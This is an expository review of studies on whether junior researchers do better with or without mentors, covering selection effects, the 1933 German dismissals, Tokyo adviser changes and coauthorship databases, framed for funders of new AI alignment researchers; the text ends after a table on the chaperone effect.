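# Evidence on the Productivity of Unsupervised Junior Researchers

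## What counts as unsupervised, and how researchers' output is compared

A junior researcher is someone between their first research project and roughly their first independent post. Most are doctoral students or postdocs (people in temporary research posts after the doctorate, usually in a senior scientist's group), and some are moving from another field. They normally learn from a mentor, a more experienced person who gives them regular guidance on research. A doctoral student's formal mentor is the adviser. Some junior researchers work without a mentor, because they lost one or received funding to work alone. Economists and others who study science have tried to find out how much worse or better these researchers do.

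A funder can give a newcomer to research a grant to work alone, or pay for a place with a mentor, which also takes up part of a senior researcher's week. Funders face this choice in AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. They have given many newcomers individual grants, and they have also paid for MATS, a fellowship that places new alignment researchers with mentors for about three months. To choose well, a funder would need to know what the same newcomer would produce under each arrangement. Nobody can observe both, which causes most of the difficulty in this literature.

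### Supervision and independence

Research is unsupervised when a junior researcher chooses it and carries it out with no senior person regularly reviewing the work. Having an adviser on record does not guarantee regular review. Montgomery, Sancheznieto and Dahlberg (2022), in *Academic Mentorship Needs a More Scientific Approach*, complain that scientists often call the head of a laboratory a "mentor" when that person only manages the people in it. *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (National Academies, 2019) defines mentorship more strictly, as a working alliance, kept up over time, that provides both career help and psychological support. Databases of theses and coauthors record who the adviser was but not what the adviser did, so a student whose adviser never reads a draft counts as mentored. This probably makes mentoring look less effective than it is.

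People who argue about supervision also tend to conflate four things: whether the newcomer has a mentor, how good the mentor is, who picks the research questions, and whether the newcomer works in a team. These can easily vary independently. A doctoral student can have an attentive adviser and still choose every question. A postdoc in a large laboratory may have plenty of colleagues and a famous boss but no say over the project. Volunteers on a shared software project may have no mentor but still have peers who catch their mistakes within the day.

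Independence means control over one's own research questions, with or without a mentor. Researchers usually measure it by how separate a researcher's work is from the mentor's. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, sort the papers of mentors and their protégés (the researchers they trained) into topics, then calculate the share of each protégé's topics in which the mentor never published. A protégé who works on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones scores one half. Another measure is the share of papers that a student writes with the adviser. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022), that share during the doctorate was 49% for researchers classed as highly independent, 61% for the moderately independent and 69% for the weakly independent. Neither measure can be calculated for someone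 who never had a mentor, so findings about independence do not carry over directly to newcomers working alone.

AI has complicated the definition. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, raise the possibility that language models could substitute for the informal knowledge that newcomers used to get from insiders, such as how to design an experiment or a field's unwritten rules. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a roughly two-year trial that randomly assigns such a tool to some of a group of doctoral students and junior women economists. A newcomer whose only feedback comes from an AI tool is still unsupervised, since no senior person reviews the work. But working alone in 2026 differs from working alone in 2016, and most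 of the evidence on the subject comes from the earlier conditions.

### Better mentor, lost mentor, no mentor

Studies of mentoring make three different comparisons, and only one of them matches the funder's choice.

The easiest comparison to make is between better and worse mentors, or between different kinds of mentor. Nearly all doctoral students have an adviser on record, so the data are plentiful. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), for instance, compares the students of early-career and late-career advisers. Good randomised studies often make this kind of comparison too. The trial in *Grant writing coaching groups* placed 367 American faculty members and postdocs in 76 groups and randomly varied whether their scientific mentors took part in a structured or an unstructured way. Submission rates did not differ, but among the faculty members, the odds of winning any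 grant were 1.87 times as high with structured involvement. Because every participant had a mentor and got coaching, the result can help someone design a mentoring scheme but not decide whether to have one.

Other studies compare people who kept a mentor with people who lost one, in many cases because the mentor died. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, an NBER summary of research on 452 elite scientists who died before retirement, reports that their collaborators published about 40% fewer articles afterwards. Collaborators include established professors as well as protégés, so the figure is only a loose guide to the effect on students. Losing a mentor also differs from never having one. A sudden loss disrupts unfinished projects and may close a laboratory, which makes the effect of having no mentor look larger. But someone who loses a mentor in the third year has already had two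 years of training, which makes the effect look smaller. It is hard to say which bias is stronger.

A funder choosing between a solo grant and a mentored place needs a comparison between having a mentor and having none, which is the rarest kind. Universities seldom enrol doctoral students without an adviser, so there is no ready-made unmentored group. People who work alone outside institutions leave few records, and those who give up before publishing leave almost none, so a search of published work finds mainly the successes. Programmes that could create a clean comparison prefer to choose their own entrants. Rejected applicants often find guidance elsewhere, so they rarely form an unmentored group either.

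The evidence is thin. Williams, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Mentoring strategies to support diversity in research-focused junior faculty*, screened 1,842 articles for evaluations of mentoring in American academic medicine and kept 27, with samples ranging from 8 to 1,708 people. Most of the articles they read in full were excluded because they had no suitable measured outcome. The 27 they kept measured something relevant, with or without an unmentored comparison group.

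### What to count

Every measure of a researcher's output has a fault, and several of the faults bear unequally on people with and without mentors.

Citations are the usual proxy for influence, but they arrive slowly, depend on the size of the field, and increase when a well-known mentor's name is on the paper. Xing and colleagues address some of these problems by counting only citations from the first five years and dividing them among the authors, so a paper with 30 citations and three authors counts as 10 for each author. The division is even regardless of who did the work. Five years is also a long wait for a funder deciding whether to renew a three-month fellowship.

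First-author papers are meant to identify the person who did most of the work, and in many sciences they do. In fields that list authors alphabetically, they only identify whose name comes first. A worse problem for comparing supervised with unsupervised researchers is that a person writing alone is always the first author, which favors the unsupervised. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) describes a chaperone effect, in which having published in a journal alongside a senior mentor is crucial to becoming a corresponding author there later. This favors mentored researchers, whose records may partly reflect the mentor's introduction.

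The jobs that researchers get reflect what employers think of them. Mentors write the reference letters and sometimes do the hiring, so a programme could place more of its people in jobs without improving anyone's research. Whether people stay in the field is easier to observe, but some leave for good reasons, and a funder might be glad to have helped a newcomer learn in six months that they were unsuited to the work.

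Different measures can also give conflicting results. Xing and colleagues cite earlier findings that protégés from large groups perform better academically but are less likely to stay in academia. A study that counts only the papers of those who stayed would rate large groups highly and miss the people who left. Xing and colleagues' own data are similarly limited, since every scientist in them published at least 20 articles.

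The most common measure, a plain count of papers, is also losing its value fastest. Kusumegi and colleagues compared scientists who had begun drafting with language models with similar scientists who had not. The adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, the main archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, and by 60% on SSRN, its counterpart in the social sciences. Those data end in June 2024, and several generations of models have been released since. The same study found that polished writing had stopped being a sign of quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. The researchers worry that reviewers will fall back on pedigree and affiliation. Newcomers working alone have neither, so acceptance by journals and conferences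 may become a less fair measure of their work.

By October 2026 arXiv had limited every submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris (2026) called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of the limit. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a new record of 42,152 for October. Growth has been steepest in areas close to alignment research. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, puts the rise in arXiv's AI category at more than sixfold in two years.

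A newcomer writing with any care would produce far fewer than two papers a month, so the cap will hardly affect the researchers discussed here. It matters as a sign of how little work a paper now takes. A funder who compares this year's fellows with those of 2022 by counting papers will mostly measure the change in tools. Comparisons within one year are safer, provided both groups use AI about equally.

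### Selection effects

Even a perfect measure would not by itself show whether mentoring affects output, because people with mentors and people without them usually differ before any mentoring starts. A difference in outcomes caused by who entered each group, rather than by how they were treated, is called a selection effect. An invented example shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a mentored programme, and the mentoring has no effect. Of these applicants, 100 are strong and will each publish with probability 0.6. The other 900 will each publish with probability 0.1. The selectors admit 80 of the strong applicants and 20 of the rest.

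| | Strong | Others | Expected to publish | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted (100) | 80 | 20 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 50% |
| Rejected (900) | 20 | 880 | 12 + 88 = 100 | 11% |

The programme can truthfully report that its fellows publish at more than four times the rate of the people it turned down, but choosing better applicants also raises that figure.

In *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output*, Jacob, Gacad and colleagues (2020) studied a programme that offered cancer researchers two five-day summer schools and two years of mentoring. They compared its 55 fellows with 47 rejected applicants. After the application year, 65.5% of the fellows published in the programme's field, against 31.9% of the rejected applicants. But the fellows were also more likely to have published in it before that year (36.4% against 14.9%). Adjusted for time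 since application, the fellows' odds of publishing (the chance of publishing divided by the chance of not publishing) were 3.8 times as high. When the researchers also adjusted for earlier publications and years since the first degree, the ratio fell to 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5.

Some of the 2.9 odds ratio may well be due to the mentoring, and some may be due to whatever the selectors saw in the applications, which they had rated for qualities such as commitment and likely career development. By comparison, the programme in the invented example has an odds ratio of 8 despite having no effect. All the applicants in the real example also held full-time research posts, so those rejected presumably had some guidance at work, which would tend to hide part of any true effect.

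Other researchers use matching instead of the statistical adjustment Jacob and colleagues used. They compare people who differ in treatment but resemble each other on recorded traits. If the invented data recorded strength, matching would work perfectly, since strong applicants publish at 60% whether admitted or not. Real data contain only proxies for strength, such as an earlier paper. Suppose half of the strong applicants and a tenth of the others had an earlier paper, and the selectors looked only at strength. Among people with an earlier paper, 58% of the admitted and 15% of the rejected then publish. Among those without one, the figures are 44% and 11%. Averaged over the admitted, matching reduces the false gap only from 38.9 percentage points to 37.5. A matched comparison is trustworthy to the extent that the researchers recorded what the selectors could see, and they often did not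 record most of it.

Random assignment removes this problem. If the programme chose its 100 participants by lottery, it would admit about 10 strong applicants and 90 others, and about 15 of the 100 would publish. About 135 of the remaining 900 applicants would publish, which is also 15%, so the comparison would correctly show no benefit from the useless programme. With only 100 places, chance could still produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points in either direction, so a small trial can easily miss a modest benefit.

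*The Effects of a Women's Mentoring Workshop on Career Outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a political science workshop followed by periodic small-group meetings. Participants rated it well, and two years later they felt a stronger sense of belonging in the profession, but it had no other detectable effect on their careers. Without a control group, the good ratings would probably have been taken as evidence that the workshop worked. Few programmes run such trials, partly because a lottery means turning away applicants whom the selectors believe in. A programme could instead admit its clear favourites and draw lots only among borderline applicants, but the trial would then measure the effect only on that group.

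When supervision isn't assigned by lottery, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's treatment for reasons unrelated to their ability. If illness took away the mentors of half the fellows in the invented programme, regardless of the fellows' talent, each half would still contain about 40 strong people and 10 others. Both halves would publish at 50%, and the comparison would correctly show that the mentors had made no difference. For doctoral students, the best-known event of this kind is the expulsion of professors from German universities under the Nazis. The weakest assumption is usually that the event changed nothing else that matters for the students' work. Researchers have to argue for this case by case, using what is known about the departments where the students remained.

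## Doctoral students whose professors were dismissed or left

In April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university teachers who were not. German universities lost some of their most eminent mathematicians, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated at once, so they could hardly keep advising their doctoral students, even informally.

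In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals as a natural experiment. He followed 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Some of their careers ran into the 1980s, so he could study their later work as well as their first publications.

### How the dismissals changed departments

Waldinger counts anyone with the right to lecture as a professor, which gives 224 mathematicians in 33 departments at the start of 1933. By the end of 1934, 41 of them (18%) had lost their posts or resigned because of the regime's policies. They were younger than the professors who stayed (43 on average, compared with 50) and far more productive. They had written 31% of the profession's articles in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and their articles received 47% of the citations.

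Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, Berlin 5 of 13 and Breslau 3 of 6, while 15 departments lost none. Most vacancies stayed open for years because the German states didn't want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension, and few suitable mathematicians were looking for a post.

To measure what each department had lost, Waldinger scores every professor by the articles they published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. He adds up the citations those articles received over the next fifty years and divides by eight, the number of publication years. For example, two articles with 10 and 6 citations give a score of 2. A department's quality in a given year is the average score of its members. Since the scores exclude articles published after 1932, a department's average changes only when someone joins or leaves.

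A department's average quality score can rise when it loses a professor. If three professors have scores of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, and it rises to 2.5 if the professor with the lowest score leaves. The average rose in 10 of the 18 departments that lost staff, including the one at Aachen's technical university, which lost three of its seven mathematicians. These departments help to show whether students suffered from having fewer professors or from having less distinguished ones, because they lost staff without a fall in average measured quality.

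### The effect on students

About 30% of students from the ten best departments published their dissertation in a top journal, compared with 18% of other students, and 25% eventually became full professors, compared with 12%. But outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, so these gaps reflect the students' talent as well as the teaching.

Waldinger controls for this sorting in three steps. He compares each department with itself in other years, which removes the effect of whatever always made Göttingen attractive. He then compares the change in departments that lost professors with the change in other departments over the same years. The government ran the universities centrally, so its quotas and other policies affected all departments alike and cancel out. Finally, he uses only the changes in faculty quality that the dismissals caused. A department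 with a rising reputation attracts both better professors and better students, so including changes that came from reputation would attribute the effect of the students' ability to the professors.

In simplified form, his model is:

student's outcome = *a* × faculty quality + *b* × students per professor + department + year + sex and nationality + chance

The number of interest is *a*. Suppose, as an invented example, that the dismissals lower a department's quality by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). Suppose also that the share of its students who publish in top journals falls by 6.5 percentage points more than elsewhere. Dividing 6.5 by 0.5 gives an effect of 13 points for a full standard deviation. Waldinger's actual calculation does this for all departments at once, and estimates *b* from the dismissals at the same time. It produced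 these results:

| Outcome | Average for the 690 students | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

Each effect is slightly more than half the average. One standard deviation is the difference between about one student in five becoming a full professor and nearly three in ten.

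The method requires that students in the damaged departments would otherwise have followed the same trend as students elsewhere. Waldinger checks that the trends matched before 1933. He also finds that excluding Jewish students, whose departure might have explained the result, doesn't change it. Talented students may have avoided the weakened departments after 1933, which is harder to rule out. Students of the time changed university about once on average, and some 30% did so at least twice. If the best ones went elsewhere, their move explains part of the estimated effect. The data also omit everyone who didn't finish the doctorate, including students who gave up after losing a professor, so the estimates probably understate the harm.

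The results don't separate training from sponsorship either. An eminent professor can teach a student to pick better problems, and can also write a recommendation letter that gets the student a job. Waldinger notes that recommendation letters from the period are strikingly similar to modern ones.

Times Higher Education reported in 2010 that Waldinger had found that neither the fall in the number of professors nor the larger number of students per professor explained the harm to students. That is surprising if supervision time is scarce, but his ratio is only a rough measure of supervision time. It counts all mathematics students, most of whom became schoolteachers, and only about 8% took a doctorate. A higher ratio meant fuller lectures, but not necessarily more dissertations for each professor to read.

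According to the same article, the students whose careers suffered most had highly cited supervisors. If interruption alone had caused the harm, it should have mattered little how well known the lost supervisor was. The students of famous professors may also have had more to lose, since they could have expected better careers.

### The professors who stayed

In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts did not become less productive when good colleagues in their department were dismissed. A version of the paper that compares these professors with doctoral students reports that the quality of the local department made no difference to professors' output, although the quality of their coauthors, who could work anywhere, mattered a great deal.

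This makes the result for students more convincing. If the dismissals had harmed students mainly by disrupting whole departments, the remaining professors' work should have suffered too. Disruption could still harm a beginner more than someone with an established research programme, so the companion study weakens the disruption explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. A professor in Göttingen could write to a collaborator in another city, while a student depended on people at the university. This is plausible, but students are also less skilled than professors, and skilled researchers may need less help. A newcomer today who works alone but has plenty of contacts online might cope fairly well if the students mainly lacked a network, but if they mainly lacked skill, such contacts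 would be a poor replacement for a mentor.

### Students reassigned in Tokyo

Waldinger measured whole departments, but a student's own adviser may matter more than the department's average. Comparing the students of different advisers can mislead, because promising students may seek out successful advisers. Angrist and Diederichs (2024), in *Dissertation Paths*, suspect that this happens in eight highly selective economics programmes. Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, avoided this problem in their study of the physics programme at the University of Tokyo.

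Physics students there join a professor's laboratory when they begin a two-year master's degree, and most who go on to a doctorate remain in the programme for another three or four years. When a professor retires, moves or dies, the students usually stay, and a more junior member of the laboratory, or sometimes a professor in a closely related field, takes them over. Kikuchi and Nakajima collected records of 1,484 students who earned doctorates in cohorts from 1970 to 2004, and of their 119 advisers. About 14% of students changed adviser between the two degrees, just over half of them because the adviser had left. The researchers excluded students who switched on their own initiative, since a bad match could have caused both the switch and weak results.

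They measured output by articles in twelve leading journals, dividing credit among coauthors. For each group of students who started together under one adviser, they calculated how much more the students' output grew during the doctorate than during the master's. This removes the part of a student's growth that is constant across the two degrees, such as steady talent. They then subtracted the same figure for an earlier group that had kept the same adviser throughout. For a group that changed adviser, the result is the difference in quality between the new adviser and the old one, plus chance.

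A new adviser can be better or worse than the old one, so these differences may average out to nothing even if advisers matter a lot. Kikuchi and Nakajima therefore squared them. If half the replacements add 0.6 papers and half cost 0.6 papers, the average change is zero but the average square is 0.36. In their model, the extra squared variation among groups that changed adviser equals

2σ²(1 − ρ)

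where σ is the standard deviation of adviser quality and ρ is the correlation between the old and new advisers' quality. They did not know ρ, but no correlation can be lower than −1, so the expression can't exceed 4σ². Dividing the extra variation by four therefore gives the smallest value that σ² could have. In the invented example this is 0.09, so σ is at least 0.3 papers.

With the real data, having an adviser one standard deviation better raised a student's doctoral output by at least 0.54 standard deviations. The gain in first-author papers in leading journals was 0.64, more than the 0.39 the average student published.

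The finding held up in several checks. The effect remained when the researchers excluded retirements, which students might foresee when choosing a laboratory, and used only departures that students can seldom foresee, such as moves and deaths. It shrank but did not disappear when they gave students no credit for papers written with the adviser. It almost always vanished, as it should, when they treated each departure as if it had happened one cohort earlier. They also tested whether students were affected when a professor in a neighbouring laboratory left. These estimates were erratic, and the only statistically significant one implied that such professors had about a third of an adviser's influence.

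One weakness is that the result depends on matching. When Kikuchi and Nakajima compared groups before and after a departure without matching, output became only slightly more variable. The increase in variability was clear once they matched groups that lost an adviser with groups whose advisers had been similarly likely to leave. Matching is reasonable because the two sets of advisers differed, but the finding would be stronger if it also appeared without matching.

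The average effect of losing an adviser bears more directly on supervision. Kikuchi and Nakajima repeated their comparison without squaring the differences and found that students who changed adviser did slightly better, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Losing an adviser therefore did no detectable harm on average to students who finished, in a programme that promptly found everyone a new one. But the sample includes only students who earned a doctorate within six years of enrolling, so it omits anyone who quit or fell far behind after an adviser left.

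The researchers take the lack of an average effect as evidence that the extra variation came from differences between advisers, since a disruption that hurt everyone would have lowered the average. But some students may have done worse after their adviser left, while others did better with more freedom. Output would then vary more with no change in the average, even if all advisers were equally good. In that case, the 0.54 figure would partly measure differences between students and would no longer be a minimum.

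### When eminent scientists die

A prominent senior researcher can also hold others back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the 452 deaths after which collaborators published about 40% fewer articles. They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, roughly 5% of the profession in the United States, and selected those who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each article that such a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they defined a small field of articles that PubMed rated as similar in content. They then compared 3,076 of these fields with 31,142 fields around similar articles by eminent scientists who were still alive.

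PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time, researchers ask* reports that articles by people who had never collaborated with the dead scientist rose by an average of 8% after the death. Within five years, this had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, so a 40% fall in their output removes about 4% of the total, while 8% growth in the rest adds about 7%. The outsiders' articles also drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

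Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists had used their control of funding or journals to keep others out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since most of the new work appeared in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the remaining scientists were a tight-knit group or where the dead scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding and journals.

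The study by Azoulay and colleagues doesn't establish that junior researchers do better once powerful seniors are gone. The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) credits "new people and ideas" with reviving the fields, but these people were new to the field and not necessarily to research. An established professor who moved over from a neighbouring subject counts as an outsider. Azoulay and colleagues identified individual authors from a roster of American medical-school faculty and recipients of federal health research grants. Trainees can be recognised in it only if they later obtained a faculty post, so the study can't measure how much of the new work came from students and postdocs who left research. The physicist Max Planck, whose remark inspired the study's title, expected a new generation to carry new ideas forward, but Azoulay and colleagues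 note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept radical new theories more slowly than novices do.

Even a junior outsider could have been supervised. A postdoc who entered a dead scientist's field, for example, could have had an attentive mentor in another field. The study is evidence that a dominant figure can narrow the questions that other people pursue, which concerns independence more than supervision. Its findings may not extend far beyond the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to subjects with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

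There is little direct evidence on students whose adviser died. Elliott, Sliwak and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine current and former students for *The Experiences of Counseling Psychology Doctoral Students Who Lost Their Advisor*. Three had advisers who died, and the other six had advisers who moved to another institution. With only nine participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how losing an adviser affected their research. Kikuchi and Nakajima counted deaths among the departures from Tokyo, but their check that excluded retirements still grouped deaths with moves.

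### A different professor or none

Few of the German or Tokyo students had to finish without a professor. Göttingen still had seven mathematics professors after the dismissals, and the Tokyo students moved to a new adviser. So both studies mostly compare better supervision with worse supervision. A funder who applies them to a newcomer without a mentor has to assume that having no mentor is an extreme case of having a poor one.

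The estimates do not support that step, because Kikuchi and Nakajima observe only the difference between one adviser and another. Suppose that a good adviser adds two papers to a student's output and a poor one adds one. Now suppose instead that a good adviser adds half a paper and a poor one reduces output by half a paper, perhaps by insisting on hopeless projects. The difference is one paper in both cases, so the estimate would be the same. But in the first case every student should have an adviser, even a poor one, while in the second, students with poor advisers would do better alone.

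Waldinger's estimate has the same limitation. It measures how outcomes change with a department's average quality, and every department in his data had professors. A score of zero on his scale means that a professor had no cited articles in the leading journals, but that professor might still have read a student's drafts every week.

The average adviser in Göttingen or Tokyo probably contributed something, given how much the better ones contributed, but this judgement rests on general knowledge of how universities work, since neither study measured it. The students were also better prepared than many newcomers who work alone. A German doctoral student of the period had usually taken four or five years of courses before starting a dissertation, and a Tokyo student whose adviser left between degrees had already written a master's thesis under supervision. Someone without that preparation might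 lose more by having no mentor.

For a funder who has already decided to pay for mentors, the choice of mentor can matter a great deal, but choosing well is difficult. Kikuchi and Nakajima estimated how much advisers differ without identifying which ones were good. Waldinger used professors' citations, which are easy to look up, but his estimates describe whole departments, and highly cited mathematicians do not always have time for students.

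## Advisers, coauthorship and breaking away in scientific careers

Better professors helped doctoral students in Germany and Tokyo, but neither set of records could show what the students gained from them or how long staying close to an adviser helps. Other researchers have looked for answers in large databases that link scientists to their mentors and to their later publications. These databases contain no dismissals or retirements that could serve as natural experiments, so selection effects are harder to remove. But they record who wrote papers with whom and on which topics, so researchers can study closeness to an adviser as well as the adviser's quality.

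### Mentors who later won prizes

Talented students tend to seek out successful mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this by comparing mentors who went on to win a scientific prize with others whose records looked similar at the time. Their data cover 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017.

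The researchers grouped mentors who were similar on 11 traits, including discipline, university rank, research topics, number of students, and papers and citations. They matched the traits that change over time for each year from the mentors' first publications until the year one member of the group won a first prize. They then compared the future winner's protégés who had graduated before the prize with the protégés of the other mentors. Students choosing an adviser could see the mentors' records but not the coming prize, so the two sets of protégés should have been about equally promising.

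Their first jobs suggest that the two groups of protégés were comparable at graduation, since nearly identical shares of both went to universities of each rank. For about ten years after graduating, though, the future prizewinners' protégés had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the others, and overtook them only later. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because an early lead normally grows. A funder who judged these mentors by their protégés' first few years would therefore have preferred those whose protégés did less well in the long run.

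The protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Adjusting for other traits of the mentors and protégés reduced these ratios to 2.1 and 1.4. The researchers summarise the advantage as two- to fourfold.

The adjusted ratios may understate the mentors' contribution because they control for the protégé's own citations. If a mentor taught someone to do more influential work, comparing that person only with equally cited people leaves out part of the benefit.

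The advantage also may not come entirely from training. Prizes often reward work done many years earlier, some of it with students, so a mentor who happened to have an exceptional student would be more likely to win one, as would the student. A prizewinner's nominations also carry weight long after a student has left. Ma and colleagues found similar unadjusted ratios for protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. The prize can't have helped those protégés start their careers, but their mentors could still have nominated them later. Having a mentor in the academy was associated with about 2.1 times the odds of election to it, a higher ratio than for having a future prizewinner as a mentor. This may reflect similar help, since the academy's members elect new members.

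The protégés in the comparison group had mentors who were as productive and as highly cited as the future prizewinners, at least until the prize. The two- to fourfold difference is therefore between two groups of protégés who all had accomplished mentors.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on topics their mentors had not studied and coauthored a small share of their papers with them. Their prize regression implies that a protégé whose share of papers coauthored with the mentor was ten percentage points higher had about 24% lower odds of winning a prize. (The article's text gives a smaller effect, equivalent to about 14%.) Whether protégés should therefore distance themselves from their mentors depends on the other evidence about working closely with a mentor.

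### Research-active advisers in economics

Angrist and Diederichs studied economics doctorates from Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Of the 2,499 advisers in their data, the busiest tenth accounted for about half of all advising relationships, while the least busy half advised fewer than 10% of the graduates.

To measure success, they counted each graduate's articles in well-cited economics journals over the six years after the doctorate. The average was 1.56 among 5,676 people who graduated between 1994 and 2017, and about half of them published none. Students with at least one adviser in the top tenth by research output published 0.7 more articles than other students. When Angrist and Diederichs considered several traits together, allowing for university and graduation year, they obtained these estimates:

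| Trait | Difference in the graduate's articles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers published one more article each in the previous five years | +0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Advisers' recent students averaged one more article | +0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Advisers had one more recent student each | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Graduate had already published with an adviser | −0.15 | −0.62 to 0.32 |
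| Thesis cited an adviser's work | +0.23 | 0.10 to 0.36 |

Angrist and Diederichs describe coauthoring with an adviser as having no effect, but the data would also fit a gain of a fifth of the average graduate's output or a loss of two fifths. Only 193 of the 5,676 graduates had published with an adviser by graduation. The model also controls for having published anything at all, which was itself associated with 1.6 more articles later. The estimate therefore depends on comparing those 193 with a few hundred others who had published early without an adviser.

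They measured shared research interests much more precisely. About 60% of theses cited work by an adviser, and those graduates later published about 15% more in well-cited journals and 22% more in the top six. This appears to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that protégés do better on topics their mentors have not studied.

Angrist and Diederichs also compared averages for whole departments to check whether sorting explained these estimates. If certain professors make students better, a department's average should rise when such a professor arrives and fall when one leaves. The average should stay the same if strong students merely cluster around those professors.

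By this test, only the advisers' own research still mattered. One more article per adviser was associated with about 0.16 more per graduate, an estimate larger but less precise than before. The advantage of having advisers with successful former students shrank to a level indistinguishable from zero, and departments that recruited such advisers saw little improvement among their graduates. The estimates for coauthoring with an adviser and for citing one became too imprecise to be useful. The test removes sorting within departments but not between them, so graduates may publish more because a department that hires a star attracts better applicants.

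This is a reason not to rely on a list of successful alumni when choosing mentors. A mentor's recent research seems to be the better guide, though not a very good one. Even with all the traits included, the researchers could explain no more than 14% of the variation in how much graduates published.

### Graduate and postdoctoral mentors

Most scientists outside economics have at least two mentors, one for the doctorate and another for the postdoc. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) compared the two mentors of 18,856 researchers in the life sciences, most of them in neuroscience. Their data came from the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. They counted a career as successful if the researcher later trained at least one student or postdoc, which about 40% did.

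The postdoctoral mentor's traits predicted success better than the graduate mentor's. For each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, a researcher's odds of staying in academic research were 8.9% higher. Liénard and colleagues also measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out joint papers. Researchers were more likely to stay if their two mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and if their own work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. Liénard and colleagues conclude that combining two mentors' expertise helps.

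Successful scientists may instead have been good at choosing postdoctoral mentors. The researchers tested whether people gained by moving from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, or by shifting towards a thriving mentor's field, and found no sign that either helped. These tests were sensible, but mentors also choose their trainees. A professor hiring a postdoc can read the applicant's papers, while one accepting a doctoral student often has little more than grades and references. If postdoctoral mentors select better, their trainees would succeed more often even without learning anything from them.

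Combining different kinds of expertise may also be riskier than Liénard and colleagues' findings suggest, because their data included only scientists who reached a postdoc. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one. But students whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to train many students of their own and also more likely to train none.

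### Learning to publish as a senior author

Mentors also know how to get work into journals. In *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much this knowledge matters, using 6.1 million papers from 386 journals published between 1960 and 2012. In many sciences, the last author is the senior scientist who led the work. The researchers call last authors "chaperoned" if they had published in the same journal before, but only in a junior position. Roughly 10% to 20% of last authors in *Nature*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Physical Review D* were chaperoned. The rest were either established, meaning they had already been last authors there, or new to the journal.

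To measure the chaperone effect, Sekara and colleagues divide the number of chaperoned authors by the number of new ones. They then divide this ratio by the one they get after randomly shuffling the names on each paper. If a journal has 30 chaperoned and 20 new last authors, a ratio of 1.5, and shuffling produces a ratio of 1.2, the effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. A value above 1 means that senior authors had already published in the journal as junior authors more often than chance would produce.

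| Journals | Average chaperone effect |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Biology | 1.41 |
| Multidisciplinary (*Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS*) | 1.68 |

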